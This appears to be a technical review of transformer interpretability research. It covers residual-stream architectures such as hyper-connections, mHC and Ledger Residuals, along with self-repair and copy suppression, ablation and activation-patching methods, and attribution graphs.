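Zhang and colleagues conclude that outer layers mainly preserve and route information while middle layers transform it. They scored attention heads by whether pairs of heads seemed to combine information or merely share it. Gemma 3 12B's maths accuracy fell most when they switched off the "combining" heads, which are most common in the middle layers, and least when they switched off the "preserving" heads. The scores are based only on the length of each head's output over time, so they can't show what a head combined. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the combining heads matter.

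Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the states of layers with higher intrinsic dimension better predicted brain activity in areas that process language (a correlation of 0.85). They interpret the peak in intrinsic dimension as the point where a model switches from building an abstract representation of the text to predicting the next token.

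### From the current token to the next

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) had already proposed such a turn, in which a language model's representations gradually lose information about the current token and form a prediction of the next one. Training scores the final state only on how well it predicts the next token. But attention at later positions also reads this position's states in the layers below, so those layers also need to supply information about the text so far.

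Voita and colleagues tested the idea on six-layer transformers with a stream of 512 dimensions. Mutual information between a token and a vector that large is very hard to estimate, so they sorted 5 million states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and calculated how many bits of information the cluster gave about each token. In the language model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. In a model trained to fill in missing words, information about the input token fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers.

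These figures are computed from each state's cluster rather than the exact state, so they measure a kind of decodability and give a lower bound on the true mutual information. If every prompt produces a different state, the exact state always identifies the current token, so the true mutual information cannot fall.

Clusters can appear to trade information about the current token for information about the forecast when only the sizes of the state's components change. Suppose a state is ax + by, where x and y are orthogonal directions. The sign of a encodes which of two tokens is current, and the sign of b encodes which of two forecasts the model makes. In an early layer, a is ±10 and b is ±1. Sorting the states into two clusters then separates them by current token, so the cluster gives 1 bit about the current token and none about the forecast. In a late layer, a is ±1 and b is ±10, so the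 cluster gives 1 bit about the forecast and none about the current token. In both layers, projecting the state onto x and y recovers both the current token and the forecast.

As a second test, Voita and colleagues counted how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The results closely matched those from the clusters, but nearest neighbours, like clusters, depend mostly on the state's largest components. Both tests therefore support a shift in what dominates the state, but they are weaker evidence that information about the current token is gone. Oskin's finding that the bottom layers move the token's identity to other directions also suggests that the identity survives in some form.

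### What would show a real loss

Each sense of keeping information needs its own test. Showing that exact recovery fails would require finding different prompts whose states are identical at every position after some layer. SipIt rebuilt test prompts from a full set of states, which is evidence that exact recovery is possible.

To test robust recovery, one could add noise in proportion to each state's norm and check whether the best available reader does worse after layer 20 than after layer 5. To test decodability, one could train the same kind of probe at every layer after subtracting the average state and rescaling all directions to the same variance. A drop in the probe's accuracy would then reflect more than a change in the states' scale, though the information might still be available at another position.

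Testing whether a model uses the information in a state requires an intervention. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one layer with an average state, which contains nothing specific to that token, and measured how much the model's answer changed. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the state of any token in the problem affected the answer until about the middle of the model, but had little effect after that. The late states at those positions may still identify their tokens, but the model has already extracted the information it uses for the answer.

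### What late layers contribute

Csordás and colleagues also skipped whole layers in Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model at earlier positions barely affected the computation at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet these late layers mattered about as much as earlier ones for the prediction at their own position. The logit lens also began to agree with the model's final prediction around the middle of the model. The late layers therefore seem mostly to adjust the next-token prediction and to compute little that other positions use.

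More surprisingly, harder maths problems and questions with more steps did not make the model rely on deeper layers. This seems to conflict with the J-lens readings from Claude Opus 4.5, in which the intermediate results of a calculation appeared in order in the second half of the model. This may be partly because Csordás and colleagues scored depth by a layer's effect on later positions, which would miss a calculation that runs up through the layers at a single position. But they also found that late layers in Llama depend little on one another's output. That is harder to reconcile with the readings from Claude, so the two models may work differently.

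If late layers work mostly independently, everything they need has to be in the stream at the same time. Csordás and colleagues therefore suggest that the stream's width may be an important bottleneck. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) provide some relevant evidence in *Variable-Width Transformers*. They trained models whose layers narrow to 30% of the usual width three quarters of the way up and then widen again. Each layer reads and writes only some of the stream's coordinates, and the rest pass by unchanged.

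Models with narrow middle layers predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters at every size tested. At 2 billion parameters, their loss was 2.726, compared with 2.751 for the ordinary model. To keep the parameter count equal, the narrow-middle model's widest layers need about 3,100 dimensions, compared with 1,600 in the ordinary model. The stream is as wide as the widest layer, so it can carry more while the middle layers work on less. The wider stream doesn't fully explain the improvement, because models that were widest in the middle also had wider streams but did worse than the narrow-middle models. Wu and colleagues report that the narrow-middle models also show less collapse in their middle-layer states, which is further evidence that good prediction doesn't depend on the dip.

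## Models with separate streams for keeping and overwriting

An ordinary transformer has to keep and revise information in the same residual stream. Several recent designs add a second store. If keeping and revising information interfere with each other, training should lead such a model to leave one store mostly unchanged and revise the other.

### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections, a design from 2024, keep n parallel streams at each position, each as wide as an ordinary residual stream. The attention and MLP layers stay the same size. If X is a matrix with one stream per row, an attention or MLP layer F updates it as

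X′ = B X + cᵀ F(a X)

The vector a contains n weights that determine how much of each stream F reads, and the vector c contains n weights that determine how much of F's output goes to each stream. The n × n matrix B mixes the existing streams. The model computes a, B and c from the current state and some learned constants.

Suppose a model has two streams, with a = c = (1, 0) and B the identity matrix. F then reads from and writes to only the first stream, and the second passes through unchanged. If both rows of B are instead (1, 0), B overwrites the second stream with a copy of the first.

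Mixing happens at every layer, so small amplifications multiply. An increase of 10% per step becomes a factor of 3,000 after 84 steps. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, measured peaks of about that size in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss suddenly rose during training. Their manifold-constrained version, mHC, requires the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. The largest amplification then fell to about 1.6. (It is not exactly 1 because the model enforces the constraint only approximately.)

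The constraint also limits what mixing can remove. When the columns sum to 1, mixing leaves the sum of the streams unchanged, which rules out the overwriting example above. Mixing can still erase the differences between streams. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix B with every entry set to ½ satisfies the constraint but makes the two streams identical.

The 27-billion-parameter mHC model, which has four streams, finished training with a loss 0.021 lower than an ordinary model's. It scored 53.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the ordinary model scored 46.7%. DeepSeek has since built mHC into its V4 models, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

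### What four streams do in trained models

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the change this undid.

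For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one undid most of the change (81% for stream 0 and 75% for stream 2). For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% and restoring stream 1 undid 67%. In every pair that included stream 1, restoring it helped less than restoring the other stream. Peng and colleagues call streams 0 and 2 redundant, and they found no pair in which both streams had to be restored for the model to recover.

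However, a recovery of 75% doesn't show that either stream can replace the other. For small changes to the prediction, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If two streams shift the prediction by the same amount in the same direction, removing both causes four times the divergence of removing one, so restoring either eliminates 75% of it. The experiment shows that some streams matter more than others, but it did not test whether any of them keeps information while others revise it. The model was also weak, passing a check of its factual knowledge on only 65 of 21,919 prompts.

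Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined a far larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. Judging by the weights, a typical attention or MLP step uses about two of the four streams, and the streams it uses change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 have the largest reading weight at 32 of the 44 steps in the first 22 layers, while streams 2 and 3 have it at 36 of the 42 steps in the remaining layers. Streams 2 and 3 might be storing early results until later layers use them, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the streams' contents stay the same.

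The second half of the model hardly mixes its streams. Switching off mixing there raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only 1.9%, compared with 41% in the first half. In the later layers, then, a stream changes almost only when a component writes to it, which makes it suitable for storing information.

Extra streams can also go largely unused. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports that in smaller models with hyper-connections, one stream came to hold most of the signal and most of the interpretable features, so these models worked much like single-stream ones. The streams are interchangeable at the start of training, and making them differ from the outset reduced the imbalance and improved performance.

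### A preserved stream in diffusion models

The clearest division between keeping and revising comes from non-autoregressive models, which do not predict text one token after another. One kind, the masked diffusion model, receives a text with some tokens hidden, attends in both directions, and predicts all the hidden tokens at once.

Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, trained multi-stream diffusion language models with 16 layers and about 337 million parameters. In the two-stream version, both streams start as copies of the same vector. From the second layer to the ninth, one stream receives only 6% of the reading weight and 3% of the writing weight.

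This preserved stream still holds useful information. At the ninth layer, the researchers replaced the stream with its value from just after the first layer, and the loss rose by at most 0.006 nats. When they instead shuffled the stream's states among visible positions, the loss rose by 0.37 nats, so the information is specific to each position.

The other stream accumulates evidence about the hidden word that the model has to predict. To measure this, the researchers also hid a visible word that had helped the prediction, then restored only this stream to its original value at the position of the word being predicted. Restoring it in the second layer undid 5.9% of the damage to the prediction, and restoring it in the ninth undid 88.9%, so by then the stream held most of what the model had gained from the visible word. These figures are averages over 179 pairs of words that the researchers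 chose because hiding one strongly affected the prediction of the other, so they don't describe typical pairs.

The model uses the preserved stream again in its later layers. After the thirteenth layer, copying the preserved stream over the other stream at visible positions raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while copying in the opposite direction raised it by 0.15 nats. A separately trained model with a billion parameters also kept information and reused it later, although in that model the evidence reached both streams at the hidden position.

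Autoregressive models trained on the same text divided the work between their streams much less clearly. The table shows the least-read stream's share of the reading in the middle layers.

| Streams | Diffusion, hidden positions | Diffusion, visible positions | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 47% |
| 3 | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 4 | 5% | 8% | 12% |

With two streams, the autoregressive model reads both almost equally. With three or four, it reads one stream less in the middle layers and more in later ones, but that stream moves away from its early state sooner than in the diffusion models. This is a little surprising, because one might expect the conflict between keeping and overwriting to be worse in autoregressive models. An autoregressive position has to supply its own token to later positions and also predict the next one, whereas a visible position in a diffusion model has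 nothing to predict.

The second stream still helped the autoregressive model. It lowered the loss by 0.028 nats compared with a single stream whose layers could adjust how strongly they read and wrote, while the reduction in the diffusion model was 0.034 nats. A model can therefore gain roughly this much without setting one stream aside for keeping information.

### Ledger Residuals

In hyper-connections, any division of labour has to emerge in training. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, built one into the architecture. The design, called Ledger Residuals, has a scratch stream D that layers can erase and an answer stream C that they can only add to:

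D′ = D − e (k·D) k + w g(y)

C′ = C + s P(D′)

Here y is the output of an attention or MLP layer, which reads D together with a little of C. The layer subtracts some of D's content along a learned direction k and then writes new content. The gate e controls how much it erases, w controls how much it writes, and s controls how much of the scratch stream it adds to the answer. Both g and P are learned maps. By the end of training, the model computes its predictions from C alone.

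Vemula built the design to test an explanation of massive activations, the huge values that many models produce at the first token. The explanation is that these values are a makeshift way to keep something stable in a stream that has to serve as both scratch space and answer. If so, a model with a protected answer stream should not need them.

The answer stream developed them anyway. The first column below compares the average size of the largest coordinate with that of the median coordinate in models with 290 million parameters. The second compares the size of the most prominent coordinate at the first token with its average over all tokens.

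| Stream | Largest coordinate / median | First token / all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Scratch stream D | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Answer stream C | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Answer stream C, strong penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier in C was smaller than in the ordinary model but more concentrated on the first token. A heavier penalty on additions to C concentrated the outlier further. Vemula concludes that the outlier does something useful and that the model rebuilds it in whichever stream the model reads the answer from.

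The result counts against the idea that a separate answer stream removes massive activations, but it doesn't show that the model needs them. C may have inherited the outlier from D, because C adds up gated copies of D, training starts with P as the identity map, and the outlier is on the same coordinate in both streams. In the ordinary model, the outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so this baseline lacked a typical feature of massive activations. Sun and colleagues found earlier that models can predict text just as well without massive activations, which is further evidence that models don't strictly need them.

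Ledger Residuals also did not make the models better at predicting text. All versions reached about the same perplexity at each size Vemula tested (160 million and 290 million parameters). Vemula trained each version only once, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

### Erasing before writing

A model can also have an explicit way to overwrite without having a second stream. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, replaced the ordinary residual update with

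x′ = x + β (v − k·x) k

The direction k is the layer's output scaled to length 1, and k·x is the component of the stream x along k. The model also computes a target v and a gate β between 0 and 2. Suppose the stream is 2u + 5w, where u and w are orthogonal unit vectors, and that k = u and v = 3. If β = 0, the stream doesn't change, and if β = 1, it becomes 3u + 5w regardless of how much of u it contained before.

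An ordinary layer would have to compute the required addition, exactly 1 along u, from only a normalised copy of the stream. If this seriously limited ordinary layers, the new update should lower the loss a lot. It lowered the loss from 2.854 to 2.848 in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, and by only 0.001 in one the size of GPT-2 Medium. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

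The gains were larger when each coordinate of the stream held four numbers instead of one. In the smaller model, the default version of this design reached a loss of 2.833. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the erasing term, the loss rose to 2.841. About two thirds of the improvement over the ordinary model therefore remained without erasing, and probably came from the extra storage and the learned way of reading it.

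The same test with one number per coordinate gave 2.861, which is worse than the ordinary model. Erasing clearly matters within this design, but the comparison makes it look more valuable than it is, because the version without erasing is a poor substitute for ordinary addition.

### Attention over earlier layers

Attention Residuals avoid overwriting altogether by storing each layer's output separately. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let every layer choose how much of each earlier output to read. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

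input = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(q · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q · norm(vⱼ))

The vector v₀ is the token's embedding, and v₁ to vₗ₋₁ are the outputs of the earlier layers. Each layer learns its own query q. In an ordinary transformer, every αᵢ would be 1. Here the weights sum to 1, and they vary with the token because the outputs do.

A layer that doesn't need an earlier output can give it a small weight, and a later layer can still read that output at full strength, so no component has to cancel it. But each weight applies to a whole output, so a layer can't ignore one attention head and keep another from the same earlier layer.

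Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version, which adds up the outputs within groups of layers and attends over the totals. The Kimi Team, which developed the method, reports that this version matches the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute. In a test with a 48-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 44.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 73.5% to 74.6% on the broader MMLU test. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in a separate trial on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised GSM8K accuracy by 4.9 points.

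### Is there a conflict in ordinary models?

The diffusion models are good evidence that a network can benefit from keeping an early state unchanged while it builds a prediction elsewhere. An ordinary single-stream model might get some of this benefit by keeping the early state in directions that few later components write to. The evidence that sharing one stream hurts autoregressive models is much weaker. The two-stream autoregressive model improved even though it kept updating both streams, and neither protecting an answer stream nor adding explicit erasing to a single stream made much difference.

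These designs change several things at once, so their gains alone don't settle the question. In the diffusion model, learning how strongly to read from and write to a single stream lowered perplexity by 2.5%, compared with 5.7% for two streams. The second stream also doubled the storage at each position, and the study didn't include a single-stream model with the same total storage.

Better training could produce similar gains even if keeping and revising information never conflicted. Chen and colleagues found that Attention Residuals made gradients more even across layers, which might help every layer learn. But avoiding sudden rises in the loss can't fully explain the gains. In Xie and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter experiments, hyper-connections without the mHC constraint were less stable than the ordinary model, yet they scored 53.2% on GSM8K, almost as high as mHC.

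## Why the sum does not show which component mattered

In an ordinary transformer, the final state is the sum of the embedding and every component's write. The individual writes cannot be recovered from the final state alone. Even when every write has been recorded, splitting the sum does not determine how much credit each component should get for a prediction, because the writes depend on one another.

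### Many sets of writes give the same state

The residual stream's value along one direction doesn't show how much each component wrote in that direction, and neither does the whole state. In GPT-2 Small, the state is the sum of 157 vectors. Recovering them from the sum would mean solving for 19,200 unknown numbers with only 768 equations, even after accounting for each attention head being able to write in only 64 dimensions.

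In principle, someone with the model's weights could recover every write from the final state. If the model is injective, only one prompt produces a given final state, and running the model on that prompt reproduces every write. Finding a long prompt from its final state is impractical, so researchers record the writes while the model runs.

### Three examples with every write known

Suppose we know all the writes and want to assign credit for a single output score. A third method, besides direct logit attribution and ablation, is the Shapley value from game theory. To compute it for a given component, we add the components one at a time in every possible order and average how much the score rises when that component is added.

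Suppose a head writes 3 towards the right answer, and an eraser that reads this cancels 90% of it by writing −2.7, which leaves 0.3. Direct attribution gives the head a score of 3. Ablation gives it only 0.3, because removing the head also removes the eraser's −2.7, so the output falls from 0.3 to 0. The head's Shapley value is 1.65, the average of the 3 it contributes when it is added before the eraser and the 0.3 it contributes when it is added after.

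Suppose one head writes 3, and a backup head writes 3 only if the first is absent. Direct attribution gives the first head 3. Ablation gives it 0, because the backup head then writes the 3 instead. The Shapley value is 1.5 for each head, although the backup head writes nothing when the first is present.

Suppose two components write 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, so the state is (3, 4) and its length is 5. Normalising the state by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). If we remove the second write, the state becomes (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). The value along the first direction rises from 0.6 to 1, although the second component wrote nothing in that direction.

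| Measure | Question it answers | Cancelled head | Head with a backup | Second write, on the first reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | What did this write add, with everything else as it was? | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablation | How much is lost without it, after later parts respond? | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Shapley value | What does it add on average, over all orders? | 1.65 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

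All three measures are valid, but for different purposes. Researchers need ablation scores to shrink a model by deleting heads, and direct attribution to find which head wrote the answer on a particular run.

Direct attribution scores and Shapley values both add up to the output. In the cancelling example, the eraser's direct score is −2.7 and its Shapley value is −1.35, but each measure totals 0.3 across the two components. The two ablation scores, 0.3 and −2.7, total −2.4. Exact Shapley values for GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLP layers would require testing 2¹⁵⁶ (about 10⁴⁷) combinations, so one has to estimate them from a sample. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that averages a neuron's effect over many combinations.

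### The discovery of self-repair

Real models behave like both the cancelling and the backup examples. Researchers found both behaviours in 2022 in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the mover heads did much less damage than expected because later heads compensated. This is called self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether later layers compensate when a layer is removed, using a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The 1,209 prompts each asked for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would do, even though later layers may also depend on it. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.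 It was also quite regular. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance.

Some of the compensation came from later attention layers that added more after the ablation, as in the backup example. The rest came from late MLPs that had been lowering the predicted token's logit and now lowered it less, as in the cancelling example. The deeper the ablated layer, the more of the compensation came from MLPs.

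One early theory was that models learn self-repair from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so a model doesn't need dropout to develop self-repair. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they call this conjecture.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one cancelling mechanism in detail. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from zero) lowers the score of a word when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" again. The head picks up this prediction through its query, attends to the earlier "love", and writes a vector that lowers the score of "love", which makes the correct answer, "war", more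 likely.

To measure how much of the head's role this kind of suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head writes. On web text, 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions remained.

The same mechanism produces self-repair. When GPT-2 Small completes a name, the mover heads predict "Mary", and head 7 and a similar head in layer 11 write against that prediction. Ablating the mover heads leaves these two heads with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution rose after the ablation, and these two heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

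The circuit for this task contains backup as well as cancelling. Backup heads attend less to a name when a mover head has already copied it, so they copy it more strongly when the mover head is missing.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Both studies measured self-repair on narrow sets of prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on up to a million tokens of ordinary text per model. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

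Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For a single head, self-repair could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

Some of it happened without any later component changing what it wrote. If S is the final normalising divisor before the ablation, S′ is the divisor after it, L is the original logit and ΔD is the change in the head's direct effect, then

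change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) L + (S/S′) ΔD

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The fall is smaller because the reduced divisor slightly scales up everything else in the stream. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream vector because what the head writes usually points partly along the existing state.

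Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but regard this as a rough guide. The last layer of Pythia-160M is a clearer case. Attention and the MLP run in parallel there, so only normalisation comes after the heads, yet ablating one still produced self-repair.

They also found "anti-erasure" neurons, which write against a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation for a removed head. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt.

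Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair may be an uninteresting result of putting a model into states that no text produces. Alternatively, the stream may hold a draft prediction, and layers may correct whatever error remains in it, so that a later head does a task if an earlier one hasn't. Backup heads began copying names when the researchers gave them the state that the mover heads normally read, which supports this second explanation. But induction heads did not seem to have such replacements, so the explanation probably doesn't apply to every task.

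### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

Two studies from 2026 disagree about what self-repair is. Gong and colleagues treat it as the work of backups that become important only after something else fails. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small's mover heads, removing all three cut the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held those eight heads at their normal outputs, so that the heads could not respond, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

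Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activation, the same derivative and an ablation effect of zero. To find backups, they therefore remove the main heads first and rank the others by how much their ablation effects grow. This method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard score from the intact model. Holding the normalising divisors fixed raised the 94% to 98%, so the method's success was not an effect of normalisation.

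The evidence for the method is weaker outside this circuit. Its scores agreed in direction with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads it selected explained the response to ablation better than random heads did, but in three of those models they did no better than the next-strongest induction heads.

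Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. In their view, the components that seem to repair a model were opposing the ablated component all along, and ablation only releases this opposition. To test this, they varied the strength of a component's signal instead of deleting it. If λ is 1 at normal strength, 0 when the signal is neutral and −1 when it is reversed, they predict that a later component's contribution will be

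E(λ) = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants. The eraser in the cancelling example fits this, with contributions of −2.7 at normal strength, −1.35 at half strength and 0 at neutral. A component that switches on at some threshold would give a flat line followed by a jump.

Ahmad and colleagues had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the verdict. Of 81 later neurons and other directions related to words such as "true" and "false", 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 Small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

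This is good evidence that much of the response is gradual, but a straight line doesn't rule out backups. A head that writes 3 minus what is already there would also give a line with a negative slope, although it writes nothing on a normal run. The fits also use averages over hundreds of prompts. If each prompt had its own threshold, the average could look smooth even if every individual response were a jump. The resting contribution, measured before any intervention, is more informative. The clearest examples in Ahmad and colleagues' study opposed the correct verdict at rest, whereas GPT-2's backup heads as a group already supported the correct name, so both mechanisms may be real.

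Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in Ahmad and colleagues' test, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal, which does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream as deleting a write does.

### What to put in a component's place

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so its neutral value is 4. Setting it to zero moves it 4 below neutral, while an ordinary false statement moves it only 1 below. The model then receives a signal for "false" that is four times as strong as usual, instead of no signal. Ahmad and colleagues point out that standard ablations shift activations by a different, unplanned amount on every prompt.

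Activation patching has a related problem, because there are two ways to do it. One can run the model on a normal prompt and insert a component's value from an altered prompt, or run it on the altered prompt and insert the normal value. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two scores differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

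interaction = Y(normal, normal) − Y(altered, normal) − Y(normal, altered) + Y(altered, altered)

Y is the output score. In each Y, the first word describes the prompt and the second describes the component's value. In principle, every component has this issue, because the residual stream carries other information around each component to later layers. The interaction term is zero if the effects of the component and everything else simply add.

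Inserting the normal value of one of GPT-2 Small's mover heads into the altered run raised the score by 2.575, but inserting its altered value into the normal run lowered the score by only 0.294. The backup example gives the same pattern, with effects of 3 and 0, if the altered prompt leaves neither head anything to copy. Heads early in the circuit, such as those that detect a repeated name, show the opposite pattern. They matter on the normal prompt but do almost nothing alone, because other heads must act on their signal.

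The choice of prompts affects how much this matters. In GPT-2 Small, the two methods ranked heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 Medium, where the prompts were altered more heavily.

Groups of heads also interact. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads increase the lead when the circuit is intact but reduce it when the circuit is ablated.

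Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that three of the four backup heads most similar to mover heads had almost the same effect whether or not the mover heads were present. This fits poorly with the idea that backup heads are dormant while the mover heads work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took replacement values from similar prompts in which no name repeats, while Gong and colleagues describe ablation as setting a head's output to zero. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

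### Additive but not linear

Researchers sometimes justify tools such as direct attribution and the logit lens by saying that the residual stream is linear. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt asks what it is linear in. A state is a linear function of the writes, since it is their sum. But adding a vector v to the stream at layer 5 doesn't just change the final state by v, or by any simple function of v, because it also changes what later components write.

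Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x − 1), where its input x starts at 0 and two earlier components can each add 0.8 to it. Either component alone leaves the neuron's output at 0, but together they raise it to 0.6. Their separate effects therefore add up to 0, even though their combined effect is 0.6.

Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because its current state is the most recent layer's output times 1 plus every earlier layer's output times 0. If the existence of such a sum justified using these tools on transformers, it would justify using them on any network.

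The comparison leaves out that in a transformer, everything written at the last position has a direct route to the output, while in a plain network only the last layer does. Direct attribution therefore measures a real connection, and measures it exactly if the normalising divisor stays fixed. But it doesn't measure effects along the other routes, which can mislead, as in the four-layer model where later heads cancelled most of an early head's write.

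Additive methods, such as adding a direction to the stream, still often change a model's behaviour in the intended way. Hewitt suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to such additions. Hewitt concludes that each method must be judged by its own results, and that the architecture is not extra evidence for it. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer experiments that change the stream over analyses that only interpret it.

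### Following separate paths

Path patching measures each path separately by changing what a component sends along that path and leaving the input to every other path unchanged. In the cancelling example, the direct path from the head to the output contributes 3, and the path through the eraser contributes −2.7. The direct attribution score is 3, and the ablation score is the total, 0.3. In the backup example, removing the first head subtracts 3 along the direct path and adds 3 along the path through the second head.

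McDougall and colleagues used this approach on the copy-suppressing head and found that most of its effect on the model's loss came from the direct path. Part of the indirect effect ran through the similar head in layer 11. Without the first head's output, the layer 11 head suppressed more, because the word it suppresses was still strongly predicted. Leaving this one connection intact roughly halved the increase in loss from cutting the indirect paths.

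The number of paths limits the method. Ferrando and colleagues expand a two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs. If the attention weights and normalising divisors are fixed, the final state is

x + M₁x + M₂x + M₂M₁x

where x is the embedding and M₁ and M₂ are the heads' copying matrices. With 12 layers of 12 heads, a path can skip each layer or pass through one of its heads, which gives 13¹² combinations, or about 23 trillion, even without MLPs. Researchers can test only a few of these. Nor do the scores always add up, because two paths may meet at a neuron like the one that needs both inputs to switch on.

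### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs make the computation on one prompt linear by holding parts of it fixed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a transcoder to imitate the MLPs. It is a cross-layer transcoder, meaning that each feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. For a given prompt, they then do three things:

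1. They fix the attention weights at the values the model used on that prompt.
2. They fix the normalising divisors in the same way.
3. They add the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation as an error term.

The input to every feature is now exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the edges of the graph. When the model is prompted for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from there to features for saying "DAG".

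The error terms guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Without the error terms and the fixed values, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. An error term has no inputs, so the graph does not show the source of anything that passes through it.

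Better evidence comes from changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the first feature. Predictions about the whole state were reasonably accurate one layer after a change, but the errors grew quickly over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues held attention weights fixed in their perturbation experiments on individual prompts, so those experiments could not detect effects caused by changes in where heads attend.

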